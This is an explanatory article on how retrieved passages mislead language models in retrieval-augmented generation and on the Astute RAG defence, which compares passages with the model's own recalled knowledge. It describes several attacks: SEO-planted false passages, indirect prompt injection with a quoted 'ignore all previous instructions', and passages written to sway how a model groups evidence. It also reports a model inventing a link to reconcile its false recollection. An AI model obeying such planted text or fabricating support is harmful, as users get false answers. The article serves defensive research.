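# Grouping Retrieved Passages by Agreement and Checking Them Against a Model's Own Knowledge

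## How retrieved passages mislead a model

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answers a question using passages placed in its input. These passages are short pieces of text, usually paragraphs, fetched from a document collection or the web. Companies build products this way because training leaves a model with incomplete knowledge that goes out of date. Examples include Google's AI Overviews (the summaries above its search results) and the search engine Perplexity. But a bad passage can lead the model to a wrong answer, sometimes on a question it would have answered correctly without retrieval. Since about 2024, researchers have worked on catching bad passages by comparing them with one another and with the model's own knowledge.

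Take the question "What is the name of the highest mountain?", which Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, use as their running example. A retriever, which may be an ordinary search engine, looks through the collection and returns the *k* passages that match the question best. Ten is a common choice for *k*. One of them might read "Mount Everest is known as Earth's highest mountain above sea level". The system then joins an instruction ("answer the query using the retrieved passages"), the question and all the passages into one long text and gives that text to the model:

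r = LLM(i ⊕ q ⊕ p₁ ⊕ p₂ ⊕ … ⊕ pₖ)

Here i is the instruction, q is the question, each p is a passage, and r is the response; ⊕ means joining texts end to end. With decent passages, r is "Mount Everest". But the retriever chose those passages by how well they matched the question, and no step in the pipeline checks whether they are true.

### Irrelevant, mistaken and planted passages

Some of the ten passages will be irrelevant, such as a page on the highest mountain in Wales or a review of climbing boots. Others may contain honest mistakes. A scanned geography book from 1850 could name Kangchenjunga as the world's highest mountain, because surveyors had not yet established that Everest was higher. A passage may also be planted, meaning that someone wrote or altered it to make the model give a chosen false answer, such as "Mount Fuji". On the open web, an attacker can do this by putting up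 a site and using search-engine optimisation to push it into the top results. A planted passage can instead carry an instruction to the model, such as "ignore all previous instructions…", an attack known as indirect prompt injection.

Xiang and colleagues divide passages slightly differently, into useful, noisy and malicious ones, which leaves no clear place for honest mistakes. Mistaken passages should have their own category because irrelevant, mistaken and malicious passages call for different remedies. An irrelevant passage supports no answer, so a system can drop it without loss. A mistaken passage supports a wrong answer, but nobody has arranged for other passages to back it up, though errors do spread when websites copy from each other. In coordinated misinformation, an attacker plants several passages that support the same false answer in different words.

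A fraud case from 2026 comes close to this. In August, US authorities arrested Daejon Love and Taylor Chan on charges of wire fraud and conspiracy. Prosecutors say that Love posed as an American football player for the San Francisco 49ers, with Chan as his financial adviser, and that the two took about $1.3 million from at least 26 women. The charges are still allegations. The National Football League and the team told investigators that neither had ever employed Love (Hong, 2026, *Men are larp-ing as NFL players to score dates and cash*). But Love had posted as a 49ers player on Instagram, TikTok and LinkedIn, and an FBI affidavit states that these posts led search engines and AI to "occasionally" describe him as a real one. Investigators who searched for his name in January 2026 sometimes got the same result (Cohen, 2026, *How AI search aided scam from phony NFL player, fake financial advisor*).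 Some of the women had become suspicious and gone online to check. Love also posted screenshots of a Google AI Overview that named him as a wide receiver for the team (Dupré, 2026, *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women*).

Little evidence contradicted the lie. Several sites agreed, but the claim they agreed on came from one man. A model would presumably have had nothing in memory about an unknown man from Oregon. The official team roster appeared in the search results, but it contradicted the lie only by omitting a name, so a reader had to draw the inference. Michael Barrasso, whose company helps financial advisers get noticed by AI search, told Cohen that such search is "a corroboration engine, not a verification engine".

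That is not true of all current systems. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes an experiment with NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources. Popular chatbots mostly pushed back against false stories spread by foreign states. The AI summaries on search pages did worse, but still pushed back more often than not. Well-known propaganda is probably an easier test than Love was, because a search can find pages that fact-checkers have already written about it.

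### Counting the damage

To study planted passages in controlled experiments, researchers write the passages themselves, insert them among the retrieved ones and measure how the system answers. Accuracy is the share of questions that the system answers correctly, and clean accuracy is that share when no passage is planted. Attack success rate is the share of attacked questions on which the system gives the attacker's answer. A defence can push this rate close to zero and still be of little use. If someone plants "Mount Fuji" and the system replies "K2" or declines to reply, the attack has failed, but the user still has no correct answer. Studies therefore need to report both accuracy and attack success rate.

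Scoring is usually mechanical, and many experiments count a response as correct if it contains the exact text of the reference answer. A response that gives both the right answer and a wrong one could therefore pass. Some researchers have the model mark its exact answer and score only that part, which reduces the problem.

Xiang and colleagues report attack success rates of over 90% against RAG systems with no defence, in tests that typically planted one passage among ten.

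### Why the model goes along with the passages

Retrieved passages can mislead a model partly because developers want it to follow them. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes the common view that a model should usually give priority to the text in front of it over what it has memorised. RAG would be pointless without this preference, since a model could not use facts newer than its training, but the preference also leads the model to accept false passages.

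In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) tested how strongly recent models follow false context by putting one false sentence before each of 450 factual questions, mostly about creative works. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false sentence's answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. Ignorance does not explain this, because in four of the five models tested, the rate was nearly as high for the most famous subjects (94.0% to 98.7%) as for the most obscure.

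These numbers need careful interpretation because a bare assertion followed by a question looks like a reading exercise, and a model that repeats the assertion may be doing what the prompt seems to ask. When Jeripity Venkata told the models to use their own knowledge, they followed the false sentence only 6% to 71% of the time, depending on the model. The rate fell less when the models gave their own answer before seeing the contradiction, to 85.1% for Claude and 84.0% for GPT-5.5. So in many cases the models had the knowledge, and whether they used it depended on the prompt. The test also used a single false sentence, which is a much simpler input than ten web passages that disagree.

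A false passage is also more likely to mislead a model when it is well written. Longpre and colleagues (2021) made false passages by swapping one name for another, and the models they tested kept to their trained answer about 47% of the time. Xie and colleagues (2024) used fluent passages written to support the false answer, and models followed those about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata compares the two results and attributes the gap to coherence, because a passage with a swapped name still contains details that fit the original name, and a model can detect the mismatch. Someone planting false passages has good reason to use fluent ones and can easily generate them with a language model. Models also rely less on memorised answers when they are given many passages. Chen and colleagues (2022) found that with 50 to 100 passages in the input, models fell back on those answers in under 3.6%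 of cases.

Small models do badly even when the false passage is the only thing wrong. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) covers 2,350 answers that three small models gave after reading a misleading passage. In 59.6% of them the model repeated the planted name, in 36.2% it gave a different wrong answer that the passage had not suggested, and in 4.3% it answered correctly from memory. Correct answers may have been so rare partly because such small models have memorised little.

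Even an irrelevant passage, which suggests no answer, can lead a model to disregard a answer it could give unaided. Cheng and colleagues (2024), whose result Jeripity Venkata cites, tested six models on questions they could answer without added text. Adding text made the models disregard their answers in over 60% of cases, whether or not the text was related to the question.

The evidence is mixed on whether larger models are harder to mislead. *Memory vs. Context?* covers 31 models and finds that larger ones tend to favour memorised answers, with big differences between model families. *When Context Misleads* (2026) finds the opposite trend in the Qwen3 family, where resistance to misleading context declined with size. That work mostly concerns misleading worked examples in the prompt, so it bears on retrieval only indirectly, but it also found that frontier models were often misled. GPT-5.6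 Sol scored highest, giving the true answer 49.57% of the time and the misleading one 40.43%, while Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 13.56%.

Finally, plain RAG joins the retrieved passages into a single input, and every word of the response depends on all of it. Nothing limits one passage in ten to a tenth of the influence, so a planted passage that is confidently worded and closely matches the query can outweigh nine less striking ones.

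### How often memory and passages disagree

These problems matter because retrieval is often poor, and neither the passages nor the model's memory is reliable enough to settle disputes between them. *Astute RAG* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2024) measured retrieval quality and the reliability of both sources before proposing a defence. Most of the team worked at Google, and the paper was published at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2025. The main model used for these measurements, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, dates from June 2024, so the exact figures are out of date.

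One test set contains 1,042 short-answer questions from four existing collections: Natural Questions and TriviaQA for general knowledge, BioASQ for biomedicine, and PopQA for obscure subjects. Each question was searched on Google, and the paragraph matching Google's snippet was taken from each of the first ten websites that could be opened. Questions were not chosen by how well the search went, so the sample represents ordinary retrieval more fairly than test sets with artificial noise do.

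Roughly 30% of the retrieved passages contained the correct answer, a share called retrieval precision. Most of the rest were probably irrelevant rather than false. Wang and colleagues infer this from the questions where precision was zero. On those questions, the model's answers with and without passages disagreed much less often than at 10% precision, where disagreement tended to peak. If all ten passages had been false, the answers should have disagreed more often.

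A knowledge conflict occurs when the model's memory and the retrieved passages support different answers. To detect conflicts, the team asked Claude each question with and without the passages, and found that exactly one of the two answers was correct for 19.2% of the questions. This count leaves out questions where the two answers differed and both were wrong, so disagreement was more common than the figure suggests. The answer from memory was correct in 47.4% of the conflicts, and the answer given with the passages was correct in 52.6%.

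That is about 200 conflicts, of which the model's memory was right in about 95 and the passages in about 105. On these questions, searching the web gave the model a net gain of about ten correct answers per thousand, raising its overall accuracy from 54.5% to 55.5%. The effect varied by collection. Passages helped on BioASQ (from 50.4% to 58.0%) and PopQA (29.8% to 36.0%), where the model knew less. They hurt on Natural Questions (47.1% to 44.4%) and TriviaQA (82.0% to 76.7%), where the model already knew many of the answers and the passages misled it.

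Always trusting the passages, or always trusting memory, therefore gives the wrong answer in nearly half of the conflicts. Picking the right answer in every conflict would have brought accuracy to about 64.6%. That improvement of about nine points is the most that a defence that judges between the two could gain on this data, leaving aside questions that both got wrong. The near-even split is specific to this model and this mix of questions. A newer model knows more, which shifts the split towards memory, while questions about last week's news would shift it heavily towards the passages.

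### The idea of the defence

The defence has the model write down what it knows before it sees any passage, sort that text and the retrieved passages into groups whose members agree, propose an answer from each group, and choose the best-supported answer. It builds on the earlier idea of adding model-written passages to the input. *Generate rather than Retrieve* (Yu and colleagues, 2023) showed how to prompt a model for such passages, and Wang and colleagues adapted its prompt. The defence also builds on the idea of splitting passages into small groups and answering from each separately, which Xiang and colleagues introduced so that a planted passage could corrupt only the answer from its own group.

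The two lines of work differ on whether to use the model's memory. Xiang and colleagues deliberately exclude it, reasoning that nobody would need retrieval if a model's prior knowledge were reliable. Their problem therefore has a solution only when useful passages outnumber malicious ones, since otherwise even a careful human reading the same passages could not find the truth. But memory can be too patchy to replace retrieval and still be right in 47.4% of the cases where the two conflict. It is also the only source in the comparison that an attacker cannot alter by planting web pages after the model is trained.

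## Getting the model to write down what it already knows

The defence begins with an extra request to the model. The system sends the question without any retrieved passages and asks for a short document that answers it. The text that comes back is a recalled passage, a record of what the model knows about the question from its training. In Astute RAG, the prompt that Wang and colleagues wrote for this step asks for "accurate and relevant information to answer the given question". It also tells the model to write "I don't know" if the information is unclear or uncertain. In symbols:

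I = M(p, q, m̂)

Here M is the model, p is the prompt, q is the question, m̂ is the largest number of passages the model may write, and I is the list it returns, which can be empty.

For the question about the highest mountain, the recalled passage might read "Mount Everest, on the border between Nepal and China, is the highest mountain above sea level". The system adds this passage to the ten retrieved ones.

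Writing a passage takes more computation than giving a bare answer, but it provides details that the model can compare with the retrieved text, such as the border in the Everest example. Wang and colleagues tested a version in which Gemini 1.5 Pro gave a first answer and then reconsidered it using the retrieved passages. It scored 57.5%, against 59.2% for Astute RAG. That version also had no grouping step, so the comparison does not isolate the value of writing a whole passage.

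### Why the model must not see the retrieved passages first

A recalled passage is useful because it comes from a different source than the web pages. If the model has already read the pages, it will mostly repeat them. Suppose a planted passage names Mount Fuji and the model writes its recollection after reading it. The recollection may well name Mount Fuji too, and the false answer then appears to have support from both the web and the model's memory, when all of it comes from one planted page.

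*Blinded by Generated Contexts* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) indicates that models make little use of their own memory once they have passages to read. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 13B two passages that supported different answers, and selected the questions where the model's unaided answer matched neither. When given both passages, the models repeated their unaided answer only 0.9% to 2.6% of the time. That answer was wrong in these cases, so dropping it did no harm, but what a model writes with passages in view is clearly a poor record of what it knew beforehand.

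Keeping the retrieved passages out of the request also protects the recalled passage from indirect prompt injection, since an instruction hidden in a web page cannot affect text that the model wrote without reading the page. *TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) asks for the recollection only after a first filter has removed suspicious passages, and this timing is harmless as long as the request contains none of the retrieved passages. With a current chatbot, an engineer would also have to switch off any search tool that the model can call on its own.

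Even then, the two sources are only partly independent, because the model may have learned a fact, or an error, during training from the same web page that the retriever returns.

### One recalled passage or several

By default, Astute RAG allows one recalled passage per question. With that limit, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 0.69 passages on average, so it declined to write one for about three questions in ten. Wang and colleagues wanted the model to write nothing when it knows little. If it knows of several possible answers, a higher limit lets it write a passage for each.

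The higher limit made little difference. The average rose to 1.24 passages, and overall accuracy went from 61.7% to 62.0%, or about three more correct answers in 1,042. Accuracy on PopQA, the collection about obscure subjects, fell by about a point. These changes are too small to show whether the higher limit helps, but they give no strong reason to generate the extra text.

Another way to get several recollections is to send the same request repeatedly and let the wording of the responses vary. A setting called temperature controls how random each word choice is, and at temperature zero the model always takes the word it rates most probable. Zhou and colleagues take a single recollection at temperature zero because, they argue, sampling several at different temperatures may bring in invented or incorrect content. They say Astute RAG samples this way, but in that paper Wang and colleagues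 also set the temperature to zero and ask for any additional passages to cover distinct information.

Sampling the model several times can, however, help detect guesses. Its answers tend to be the same when it has learnt a fact and to vary when it is guessing, so disagreement among the samples is a warning sign. A system that does this should still pass on no more than one recalled passage per answer. If the model has learnt a falsehood, five samples will probably all repeat it, and a later step that counts supporting passages would treat one source as five.

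Temperature zero may also be the wrong setting for newer models. Unless the developer recommends another temperature, Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, uses zero for ordinary models and 0.6 for reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. For a reasoning model, generating a single recollection at the developer's recommended temperature seems the safer way to follow Zhou and colleagues' advice.

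### Labelling text as memory or retrieval

Astute RAG labels each passage as the model's own memory or as external retrieval, and the model keeps these labels on the groups it forms. The labels let the model give more weight to agreement between memory and a web page than to agreement between two web pages, which may have copied from each other. They also let anyone checking the output see whether an answer has any support outside the model.

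To find out how much the labels contribute, Wang and colleagues removed them and ran Gemini 1.5 Pro again. Overall accuracy was 59.2% with labels and 58.6% without, a difference of about six questions out of 1,042. The labels helped most on Natural Questions (50.2% with, 48.1% without), but the model did slightly better without them on TriviaQA (81.6% with, 82.3% without). Changing only the order of the passages moved Astute RAG's accuracy on Claude 3.5 Sonnet between 61.4% and 62.0%, a similar difference, so the experiment does not establish that labels make answers more accurate. They are still worth keeping because they add only a few words to the input and make it possible to trace an answer to its source.

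### Why adding the recalled text is not enough

The simplest way to use a recalled passage is to add it to the retrieved ones and ask the model for an answer. Wang and colleagues tested this under the name GenRead, after the method from *Generate rather than Retrieve*. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GenRead scored 53.6%, below both plain RAG (55.5%) and the model with no retrieval (54.5%). Compared with plain RAG, GenRead scored two points lower on Mistral-Large, one point higher on Gemini 1.5 Pro and 0.4 points higher on the small Mistral-Nemo.

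One possible cause is that models favour text written by a language model. To measure this preference, Tan and colleagues gave each model one passage retrieved from Wikipedia and one generated passage of about the same length, in random order. They kept only questions where the two passages led to different answers and exactly one of those was correct. When the generated passage was correct, GPT-4 answered correctly 91% to 95% of the time. When the retrieved passage was correct, it did so only 18% to 19% of the time, even though it had answered all of those questions correctly when it saw the retrieved passage alone. GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models showed the same pattern, and all four models also favoured passages that a different model had written.

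The obvious explanation would be that a generated passage matches what the model already believes. But the preference remained on questions where the model's unaided answer differed from both passages, which points to something in the text itself. Tan and colleagues identify two features:

- Generated passages resemble the question more closely. On the TriviaQA questions where the generated passage was wrong, its word overlap with the question averaged 0.37, against 0.18 for the retrieved one (on a scale from 0 to 1). The preference was stronger where this gap was wider.
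- Generated passages are complete, whereas retrieval systems usually cut articles into pieces of fixed length. When Tan and colleagues cut the generated passages in the same way, the preference weakened. On Natural Questions, GPT-3.5 had followed the generated passage about seven times as often as the retrieved one, and this fell to just under three times. Cutting only at the ends of sentences gave nearly the same result, so the loss of content mattered more than broken sentences did.

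A recalled passage has both features, because the model writes it as a complete answer to the question. A false recalled passage may therefore seem more trustworthy than a correct retrieved paragraph that starts halfway through an explanation. The same goes for planted passages that an attacker writes with a language model.

It is less clear how far this applies to current systems. Tan and colleagues tested models from 2023, with only one passage of each kind. Wang and colleagues' results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet do not fit a strong preference for generated text. Claude scored 82.0% on TriviaQA from memory alone, so GenRead should have scored close to that if Claude had mostly followed its own recalled text. GenRead scored 74.2%, lower than plain RAG's 76.7%. Claude's preference may have been weaker, or ten retrieved passages may outweigh a recalled one where a single passage would not. Jeripity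 Venkata's tests also suggest that models do not always prefer text they wrote themselves, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 usually followed the false sentence even after giving their own answer. The safer conclusion is that a model shown both recalled and retrieved text does not reliably pick the better source, and that which source it wrongly favors depends on the model and the set-up.

Recalled text is much more useful when the model has to examine what it is given. In another test on Gemini 1.5 Pro, Wang and colleagues had the model remove irrelevant passages before answering, without grouping the rest. Filtering only the retrieved passages raised accuracy from 53.7% to 54.8%. Filtering both retrieved and recalled passages raised it to 57.9%, and the full method, with grouping, reached 59.2%. On this model, recall and filtering produced about three quarters of the total gain, and grouping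 produced the rest.

### When the model guesses

All of this assumes that the recalled passage contains knowledge, but a model that doesn't know the answer may make one up. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a recalled passage for about 69% of the questions but could answer only 54.5% correctly from memory. If its passages were no more accurate than its answers, at least a fifth of the passages were wrong, even though it was told to admit when it didn't know.

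Newer models differ enormously in this respect. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a test of 3,000 factual questions that models answer without tools, which makes it a fair stand-in for the recall step. Its "hallucination rate" looks only at the questions a model failed to answer correctly, and gives the share on which the model produced a wrong answer:

hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partly answered + not attempted)

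Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives October rates of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Three weeks later, its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Newer versions do not always guess less. OpenAI's rate fell from 92% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% with GPT-6 Astra in September (Artificial Analysis, 2026), then rose again with GPT-6.2.

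The rate leaves out every question the model got right, so a rate of 50% does not mean that half of its recollections are false. The firm also publishes a net score, in effect the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, and combining it with the rate gives rough counts of right and wrong answers. Out of 100 questions, Claude Opus 5.5 would get about 65 right and 17 wrong, Gemini 4 Carbon 58 right and 5 wrong, and Gemini 4 Argon 48 right and 2 wrong. So about one in five of Opus's answers would be false, compared with one in 14 for Carbon and one in 24 for Argon. The model with the lowest rate is not necessarily the best for the recall step, since Carbon gives ten more correct answers per 100 questions than Argon, with two or three more false ones. The questions are deliberately hard, so all these models should do better on everyday ones.

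Wang and colleagues give an example of how the later steps handle a false recollection. The question was who plays David in *Alvin and the Chipmunks*, and the model wrongly recalled that Zachary Levi plays Dave Seville in all the films. Four retrieved passages named Jason Lee, the correct answer, and formed one group. The second group contained the false recollection and a retrieved passage, apparently because that passage also mentioned Levi, who plays another character, Toby Seville. The model gave the first group a confidence of 95% and the second 25%, and answered correctly. Still, plausible guesses will often be grouped with a retrieved passage like this, because they tend to name people and places connected with the subject.

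The guess did no damage here because four good passages supported a different answer. It is more dangerous when all the retrieved passages are irrelevant, because the guess is then the only candidate and the system may return it when it should have reported that it had no answer. A guess can also match a planted answer, since attackers tend to choose plausible falsehoods. Someone with access to the same model could ask it the question first, note its usual wrong answer and plant pages that support it, so that the model's memory would appear to confirm the planted answer.

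### When the model's knowledge is out of date

A recollection can also be stale, meaning it was correct when the model was trained but has since become false. For example, a model trained in 2021 would write that Elizabeth II is the British monarch. The option to say "I don't know" does not help, because nothing in the training data casts doubt on the answer, and repeated sampling would give the same answer every time. A model that rarely hallucinates can be just as out of date as one that often does.

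Retrieved passages are also more likely to support a stale recollection than a guess. Many web pages date from the same years as the training data and repeat the same outdated fact, so the group of passages that give it may well be larger than the group that give the current one. In that case, the model's agreement with the larger group shows only that the fact used to be true.

Astute RAG's labels give each text's source but not its date. A designer could add the model's training cut-off to the recalled passage and a publication date to each retrieved one, which would give the model some basis for preferring newer passages when they are in the minority. Tests with newly changed facts could show whether it uses the dates well. Skipping the recall step for questions about current events would avoid the problem, but the answers would then depend entirely on the retrieved passages, including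 any that an attacker had planted.

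## Sorting passages into groups that agree and choosing among their answers

Once the model has written down what it knows, the system usually has eleven short texts about the question, ten from the web and one from the model's memory. Astute RAG first consolidates them by having the model group the texts that agree with each other, summarise each group and drop whatever is irrelevant.

### The procedure step by step

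Wang and colleagues present the method as an algorithm. Its inputs are the question q, the retrieved passages E = [e₁, …, eₙ], the model M, the limit m̂ on recalled passages, and a number t that sets how many rounds of sorting the model does. It uses the prompts p_gen for recall, p_con for consolidation and p_ans for the final answer.

1. The model writes its recalled passages: I = M(p_gen, q, m̂).
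2. The system pools them with the retrieved ones: D₀ = E ⊕ I.
3. The system gives every passage in the pool a label, 1 if it came from retrieval and 0 if it came from memory. The list of labels is S₀.
4. The model consolidates the pool: ⟨Dⱼ₊₁, Sⱼ₊₁⟩ = M(p_con, q, ⟨D₀, S₀⟩, ⟨Dⱼ, Sⱼ⟩). Each item in Dⱼ₊₁ summarises one group, and Sⱼ₊₁ records where the group's members came from. This step runs t − 1 times.
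5. The model sorts once more, answers from each group and selects: a = M(p_ans, q, ⟨D₀, S₀⟩, ⟨Dₜ₋₁, Sₜ₋₁⟩).

The loop published in the paper starts at j = 1, which needs a D₁ that no earlier line produces. Starting at j = 0 fixes this. The procedure then makes t + 1 calls to the model, so three rounds of sorting require four calls.

The model receives the original pool D₀ at every round, along with the latest summaries. This gives it a chance to repair a bad summary, but its input also still contains any planted passage in full when it chooses its answer.

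The consolidation prompt asks the model to cluster documents that give consistent information and condense each cluster into one short document. The model must keep conflicting documents separate to preserve each version of the facts, and remove anything irrelevant to the question. For each new document, it must state whether the material came from memory or retrieval and list the original document numbers. Ordinary code can then use those numbers to count how many passages support each answer.

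The final prompt repeats these instructions and adds two more. The model must first propose an answer for each group, with a confidence score based on "the credibility and agreement of the information". It must then select the most accurate and best-supported answer and put it between markers so that a program can extract it.

### The Jason Lee example

In the *Alvin and the Chipmunks* question from the previous section, the model had wrongly recalled that Zachary Levi plays Dave Seville. It sorted the eleven documents as follows, where Document 1 appears to be the recalled passage:

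| Group | Documents | Source | Summary | Proposed answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 6, 9, 11 | Retrieval | Jason Lee plays David Seville in the live-action films | Jason Lee | 95% |
| B | 1, 7 | Memory and retrieval | Zachary Levi plays Toby Seville, who becomes David Seville | Zachary Levi | 25% |
| C | 3, 4, 5, 8, 10 | Retrieval | Irrelevant to the question | None | None |

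For Jason Lee, the model's stated reason was that multiple sources confirmed the information. It rated Levi lower because its own memory conflicted with the external sources and because the group introduced another character, Ian, played by David Cross.

Dropping the irrelevant passages helped a lot. Only four of the ten retrieved passages supported the right answer, but five of the other six were irrelevant, and removing them left four passages for the right answer and one against it.

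Group B is less reassuring. In the films, Toby is Dave's cousin and does not become him. The model probably made up that link to reconcile its false recollection with a web passage about a different role. The recollection should have been in a group of its own. Because it was grouped with the web passage, anyone reading only the summaries would think that the model's memory and the web agreed about Levi.

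The two confidence scores also add up to 120%, although at most one of the answers can be right, so these ratings that the model gives each group can't be read as probabilities.

### Four criteria without weights

According to Wang and colleagues, comparing the groups lets the model consider where the information came from, whether different kinds of source confirm it, how many passages support it, and how thorough it is. This list comes from their description of the method. The prompt itself mentions only credibility, agreement, accuracy and support. Neither the description nor the prompt ranks or weights the criteria.

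The criteria lead to different answers in the Jason Lee example. Lee is the more frequent answer, with four passages to Levi's two, and the model chose Lee on that basis. Confirmation across sources favours Levi if the groups are taken at face value, because only Levi's group draws on both the model's memory and the web.

In the other published example, the question is who won the Oscar for best actor when *Titanic* was nominated. The model recalled Jack Nicholson, and one web passage agreed. A larger group of three web passages covered *Titanic*'s nominations but did not answer the question. The model gave Nicholson a confidence of 100%, while plain RAG returned no answer. A single retrieved passage was enough because it matched the model's memory and nothing contradicted it.

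Now suppose that someone attacks the *Chipmunks* question. Five planted passages name Levi, two honest ones name Lee, and three are irrelevant. The verdicts depend on what the model remembers:

| Criterion | Recalled passage names Lee | Recalled passage names Levi |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Lee, if the model trusts its memory over the web | Levi, if the model trusts its memory over the web |
| Confirmation across sources | Lee | Levi |
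| Frequency | Levi, by 5 to 3 | Levi, by 6 to 2 |
| Thoroughness | Probably Levi | Probably Levi |

Thoroughness probably favours the attacker because a planted passage is written to answer this one question, whereas an honest paragraph may mention the actor only in passing. If the model's memory is wrong, every criterion favours the false answer, so no weighting of them can produce the right one. If its memory is right, the outcome depends on whether the model gives confirmation across sources more weight than frequency and thoroughness, which the prompt leaves it to decide.

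*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) offers some evidence about how models choose between conflicting claims. The researchers gave 13 open-weight models two conflicting tables of facts about made-up people, places and organisations, and attributed each table to an invented source. Eleven of the 13 preferred both government agencies and newspapers to named individuals and social media users. When the researchers showed the social media user's table twice, all 13 models switched to it. Preferences shifted by about 30 percentage points on average when both copies came from the same user, almost as much as when they came from two different users (about 34).

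These models responded mainly to repeated text and hardly to the number of users it came from. When the researchers showed the table once and listed both users in its heading, the shift fell to about 6 points and the models still preferred the government source. Telling the models to assess credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore their original preferences.

That result is fairly good evidence for consolidation. A group summary with a list of document numbers resembles the single table with two names in its heading, so it should reduce the influence of repetition. However, Astute RAG leaves the repeated passages in the input when the model picks its answer. A designer could remove them and let the model choose from the summaries alone, but the model would then lose the chance to correct a bad summary. Schuster and colleagues used multiple-choice questions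 and did not let the models reason before answering, so a stronger model that writes out how it sorts the passages may well be less susceptible to repetition.

### Everything in one call

Wang and colleagues set t to 1 by default to save tokens. With that setting, the separate consolidation step disappears, and the procedure shrinks to a recall call followed by a single call that does everything else:

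a = M(p_ans, q, ⟨D₀, S₀⟩)

The model reads all eleven texts, forms the groups, answers from each, rates the answers and selects one in a single response. A passage in one group can therefore affect the answer the model writes for another, even though the model is supposed to answer from each group separately.

An attacker can exploit this by writing text meant to influence how the model sorts passages. A planted passage might state that pages naming Jason Lee refer to a stage show, which could lead the model to sort the genuine passages into the "irrelevant" group. It might also contain a direct instruction about how to group the documents. Answering from each passage in isolation, as Xiang and colleagues do, avoids this.

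More rounds of sorting improve accuracy somewhat, with smaller gains each time. Every call still includes the full pool of passages, so no passage is isolated from the others.

### What the confidence scores are worth

The model's confidence in its work is self-reported. The method doesn't compute it with a formula or compare it with how often such answers are right.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, tested stated confidence in four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, small by current standards. They measured expected calibration error, which compares what a model states with how it performs. One sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

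ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) × |accuracy(Bₘ) − confidence(Bₘ)|

If a model's stated confidence is always 90% but only half its answers are right, its error is 0.4. With three retrieved passages per question, the four models' average errors across four sets of questions were between 0.41 and 0.58.

The results when passages disagreed are more worrying for a method like Astute RAG. Liu and colleagues gave two of the models a correct passage alone, then the same passage with two others that supported a wrong answer. Accuracy fell with the added passages, but the models' stated confidence stayed about the same. Adding irrelevant passages raised their stated confidence.

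Astute RAG can still work with some overconfidence, because it only needs the best answer to get the highest score. A model that overstates its confidence in every answer by 30 points would still choose correctly. But these models were also poor at ranking answers. The chance that a correct answer had a higher stated confidence than an incorrect one averaged 55% to 68%, compared with 50% for guessing. That figure compares answers to different questions, which is harder than comparing rival answers side by side, so it does not directly apply to Astute RAG. Wang and colleagues found that Astute RAG picked the right side in about 80% of the conflicts in their own data, which suggests that a stronger model's comparisons are informative.

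### Grading the intermediate steps

Wang and colleagues also had a language model grade the intermediate steps. It judged the consolidation correct in 98.2% of cases and the confidence scores correct in 95.0%.

These numbers don't measure whether the final answer was right. The judge received the question, the correct answer, the input passages and the full response, but its instructions were to grade consolidation only by whether it was correct given the input, and confidence only by whether it fitted the consolidated text. If five planted passages name Levi, and the model puts them in one group and rates the answer at 95%, a judge following these instructions should pass both steps. The judge's prompt states that correct consolidation and confidence do not necessarily mean a correct answer. Claude's final answers on the main test set were right 61.7% of the time, so near-perfect scores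 on these steps can coexist with many wrong answers.

The figures support a narrower claim, that a capable model can usually follow the sorting instructions and rate the groups consistently with what it wrote. Even that depends on the judge, and Wang and colleagues don't report how often theirs agrees with people. *ConflictRAG* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which describes a different system that also resolves conflicts between passages, does report this for its judge, GPT-4o, which agreed with human graders 85% of the time on 200 answers. GPT-4o also slightly favored structured output. When the team removed the annotations from their system's answers, its correctness score fell by 2.2 to 2.5%. With a judge that fallible, one could not confidently distinguish a score of 98% from one of 90%.

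### Routing between memory and passages

A simpler alternative is to skip the comparison and send each question to one source or the other. *Retrieval Augmented Generation or Long-Context LLMs?* (Zhuowan Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced such a method, Self-Route, for questions about long documents. The model is first given only the retrieved passages and either answers or writes "unanswerable", in which case it is given the whole document. Most questions never reach the second step, so the method cut computing costs by 65% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 39% for GPT-4o, with accuracy close to that of always using the whole document.

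Wang and colleagues changed the fallback for their comparison so that a model that cannot answer from the passages answers from memory. This takes little compute and handles irrelevant passages well. It came within 0.1 points of Astute RAG on the small Mistral-Nemo but trailed it by 1.6 to 3.7 points on the larger models.

Self-Route offers almost no protection against false passages. *Route Before Retrieve* (2026) describes it as "failure-driven", because the second step depends on the model declaring that the first has failed. If a passage falsely states that Mount Fuji is the highest mountain, the model can answer the question from that passage, so it answers "Mount Fuji" without using its memory.

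A router can also compare confidence in both sources before choosing. *To Trust or Not to Trust?* (2024) tested versions in which the model weighs its own answer against the context, and versions in which a fixed rule compares confidence scores. The self-guided versions did best on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, beating simply adding the context to the prompt by 24.2 and 17.8 points, respectively. They still depend on how accurately the model assesses its own answers, a weakness they share with Astute RAG's confidence scores.

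### Weighting the two sources

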